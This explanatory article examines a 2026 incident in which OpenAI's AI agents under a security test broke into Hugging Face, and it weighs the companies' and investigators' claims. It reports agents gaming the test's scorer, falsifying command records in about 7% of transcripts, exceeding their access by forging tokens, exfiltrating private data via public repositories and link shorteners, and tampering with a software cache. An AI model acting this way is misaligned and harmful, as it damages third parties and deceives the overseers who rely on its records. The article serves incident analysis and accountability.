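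Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out it was responsible through this exchange. OpenAI's report describes a more gradual realization. The matching credentials raised the possibility that both companies were investigating the same incident, and the other matches strengthened the case. By the end of July 20, OpenAI considered a connection likely, and the next day it wrote "we now know".

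That order seems about right. If the two credentials had been among those already exposed on the public web, two unrelated intruders could have held the same pair. A shared storage account and the name of an OpenAI server are much harder to explain by coincidence. OpenAI also had transcripts of its agents' runs, which METR and Redwood later read, and it had little reason to accept blame for somebody else's attack.

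The July 21 statement also said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", a claim that has held up less well. Hugging Face had cut the agents off on July 13, six days before the alert that started OpenAI's response, and that alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. Earlier, on June 27, a tool had flagged activity linked to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

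Questions about responsibility also extended to outsiders. On July 29 Mills reported, citing one unnamed source, that the outside machine was tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. The next day Hugging Face corrected its account to say that an unknown third party had set up the machine and labelled it CyberGym. ExploitGym's maintainers and their infrastructure had no part in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's August report still refers to a "CyberGym application", which may describe the software accurately but is easy to read as identifying its owner. The machine belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and Modal said that the agents had not compromised its platform.

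Knowing whose models carried out the attack doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab. People at OpenAI chose the test, the tools and the reduced safeguards, though OpenAI says it did not intend what followed.

Several other incidents came to light that summer. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's statement that those involving Irregular, a company that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) notes Anthropic's disclosure that three Claude models had got into three organisations' production systems during misconfigured tests. Evidence from these other cases doesn't show what happened at Hugging Face, even if all of them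 get called AI break-ins.

### Were the agents stealing the answers?

OpenAI and Hugging Face first explained the attack as cheating on a test by stealing the solutions. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its models had aimed to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The July 27 reconstruction originally described the five customer datasets as containing solutions, and noze's summary repeats this. On July 30 Hugging Face changed the wording to datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the tests' challenges and solutions. Delinea still called them "five datasets of benchmark solutions" in an August post.

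The METR and Redwood investigation provided better evidence on motive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of these agents were already convinced that their tasks had no valid solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

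An earlier discovery fits this. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), published on July 31 by the security company HiddenLayer, reported the recovery of some of the agents' files. They included five files copied from Hugging Face's servers that an earlier test run had left behind, among them feedback from the program that checked the agent's work. HiddenLayer declined to draw conclusions about motive from the files, but that feedback would be useful to someone trying to understand the scorer. So "cheating" was right from the start, but "stealing the answers" was at best only part of it.

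OpenAI had some control over the METR and Redwood investigation, for which three researchers spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from July 7 or later. It could also remove non-public information from their report. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

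The researchers' assignment didn't cover the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. The two reports of August 26 therefore shouldn't count as two sources for what the agents took from Hugging Face. The researchers did have the raw material on the agents' reasoning, though, and they were willing to contradict the usual explanation.

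In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered the record to show a different command from the one that ran. All the alterations the researchers found were small tests, but the researchers can't rule out that they missed more skilful ones. As far as their reasoning shows, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer and not human investigators, but an altered record misleads both.

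### Write access, changed code and shipped code

By July 27 Hugging Face had confirmed that the agents could write to its source code. This didn't prove that they had changed any of it or that a change had reached users.

On August 26 OpenAI reported that its agents had modified one private repository on July 13. They proposed the change as a draft and set off some automated checks, but the change never went into the main code, a release or a production system. noze's summary of the July reconstruction says the review found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports the same finding as no unauthorized change "that shipped", and with that wording the July finding is still correct, because the agents' change never shipped.

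The claim that the supply chain "was verified clean" also held up, but readers couldn't tell on July 16 what the company had checked. The later account described two checks. Published packages and packaged server software matched their expected hashes, so nobody had swapped them after Hugging Face built them. A review of code changes covered malicious code added before the build, which the hashes couldn't detect.

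A clean supply chain means only that the software Hugging Face distributes is unaffected, which is less than some readers may have assumed. The intruding agents did change the company's infrastructure by running their own code on 41 production servers and creating new processes with broad privileges. The company rebuilt the compromised machines.

The statement about public models and datasets is harder to assess. Hugging Face wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering but didn't describe its search. No later report mentions altered model weights. But OpenAI describes agents reusing a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken, and doesn't say who owned the repository. If it belonged to an ordinary user, the agents did alter a public dataset, though apparently for storage and not to change what anyone would learn from it.

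### "No bulk extraction" and what left anyway

In its first notice, Hugging Face described access but made no general claim about whether data had left. A hurried reader could misread its statement that "no attacker data, and none of the credentials it referenced, left our environment". The company was explaining the benefit of analysing the logs on its own servers, and the agents had already taken credentials out.

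On July 27 Hugging Face reported that it had found no bulk extraction from an internal database that the agents had read. According to Delinea's description of the underlying records, the database's audit log showed no changes from the affected machines during the intrusion, and the network flow records showed no bulk extraction. Both findings cover only one database and the machines that Hugging Face examined. noze went further and wrote that the question of whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data was closed, and that "the answer is no", but its own reconstruction listed five customer datasets that the agents had accessed.

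Four days later, HiddenLayer showed that data had left Hugging Face's systems. It found two public repositories where the agents had stored their tools and stolen files, and it retrieved 510 of the 544 items. One file contained 55 configuration records from Hugging Face's internal systems. HiddenLayer's findings are a minimum, because the uploads covered less than nine hours, about 8% of the attack's duration, and it couldn't decrypt a significant part of what it retrieved.

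The repositories holding the stolen data were on Hugging Face's own public site, so the data were still on the company's servers, but any visitor could download them. Hugging Face had also sent every file in the repositories to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where paying researchers could still get copies after the attack. A search of outgoing traffic for large transfers to suspicious addresses could easily have missed both routes.

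HiddenLayer admitted that it couldn't prove from the files alone where they came from. OpenAI's August report makes their origin much more certain, since it confirms that the agents put private Hugging Face data in public repositories. It also adds to the list:

- The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.
- They downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account.
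- They copied a 16 MB private archive of test material and uploaded it, encrypted, to a public dataset.
- Limited results from the internal database also left.

The finding of "no bulk extraction" was accurate and is consistent with all of this. A few results can leave a database without anyone copying all of it, and a file in a user's account isn't in that database. The finding therefore could not support the claim that no data left.

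OpenAI's report does go beyond another July finding. The agents had stolen a key that let them create valid access tokens, and Delinea relays that investigators had observed them using these forged tokens to read only their own private datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents used a forged token to get the 731 MB file. The July statement was not false, because it covered only what investigators had observed, but it would have misled a customer who found it reassuring.

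OpenAI does not say whether these files came from the five customer datasets that Hugging Face listed. The 731 MB file probably did, because it contained CyberGym material. If it came from somewhere else, Hugging Face's count of five datasets is too low.

### A malicious dataset and three kinds of "poisoned"

Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that the attack began with "a malicious dataset". Hugging Face's software ran the agents' code while processing the dataset, before any model could have learned from it, so this wasn't training-data poisoning.

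The August reports use "poisoned" in two senses other than training-data poisoning. OpenAI writes that its agents "poisoned" a cache in its research systems, meaning that they replaced a trusted software package with their own without authorization. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other job had run the new package. The agents also called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen the answer to their task in a way they thought the scorer would penalise.

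Poisoning was possible, though, because on July 10 an agent found 14 users' credentials and confirmed that the accounts had write access to Hugging Face. Anyone with those credentials might have altered datasets that other people train on. To rule that out, an investigator would compare every dataset the accounts could change with its version from before July 10. Hugging Face stated that it found no tampering with public datasets, but didn't say in that statement whether anyone had made this comparison.

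### Still public in September

In early September the founders of the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June, and they searched for traces of the agents' activity. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes what they found, including almost a million links that the agents had created on a public link-shortening service. Put together in the right order, the links contained more than 80,000 fragments of code and data, including Hugging Face access keys and other sensitive material. Anyone could have opened the links for more than two months.

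Many of the 80,000 items are programs that the agents tried to run, not stolen files, and a program alone doesn't show whether it worked. Comparing the 80,000 items with Hugging Face's count of 17,613 actions also doesn't show that the company missed most of the attack, because one action may have needed many fragments and the agents often repeated themselves.

The researchers told Hugging Face about the material on September 21. Hugging Face confirmed that it matched what its own investigation had found, which is good evidence that the material is genuine. The company said the items duplicated ones it already knew about and that it had revoked the access keys in July. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it had not known about this list of links.

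Revoking the keys deals with the most urgent danger, that someone could find and use them, but it doesn't show that nobody used one beforehand. HiddenLayer found a cloud credential that the agents had posted publicly on July 11 and that kept working for at least three more hours. Some information also can't be revoked, such as details of Hugging Face's internal systems, which the company asked the researchers to remove from the published dataset because they might still be sensitive.

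The claim about duplicates is plausible but harder for outsiders to check. A computer can compare 80,000 items in well under the four days between the notice and publication. But if even 1% were new, that would be 800 items. Even if every item duplicated data that Hugging Face already knew had leaked, the company didn't know about this copy, so it couldn't have asked anyone to take the links down. The link service's visitor logs, if it kept any, might show whether anyone else had opened them.

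The researchers overstate how new some of their findings are. They write that nobody had publicly disclosed these details, including that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. OpenAI had reported a month earlier that the agents accessed Hugging Face's "enterprise messaging platform", though not that they searched it. In July, Hugging Face said the only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches. Staff messages often mention customers, so that claim may need another correction, depending on what the agents found in Slack.

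A newspaper could have written on September 25: "Data that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face stayed on public links for more than two months. Hugging Face says it already knew about the data and cancelled the keys in July. We do not know whether anyone else copied the data before then or since."
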